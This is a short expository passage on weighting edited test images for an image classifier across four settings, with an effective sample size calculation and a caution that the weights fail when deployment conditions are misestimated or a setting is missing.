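In the earlier example with four settings, 1,000 edits would have weights of 2.4 for homes, 1.2 for streets, 0.32 for beaches and 0.08 for snow. They would provide about as much information as 547 equally weighted images. A tester who knows the frequencies in advance can avoid this loss by making more edits of the common settings.

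The weights depend on accurate information about the conditions in which the classifier will be used. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studies a related problem with tabular data instead of images, warns that methods that adjust weights to match a validation set become unreliable when that set does not represent later conditions. For example, a tester who estimates the frequency of snow from summer photographs will give the snowy edits too little weight in winter. Weighting also cannot account for a setting that is missing from the edits, because there are no results for that setting.
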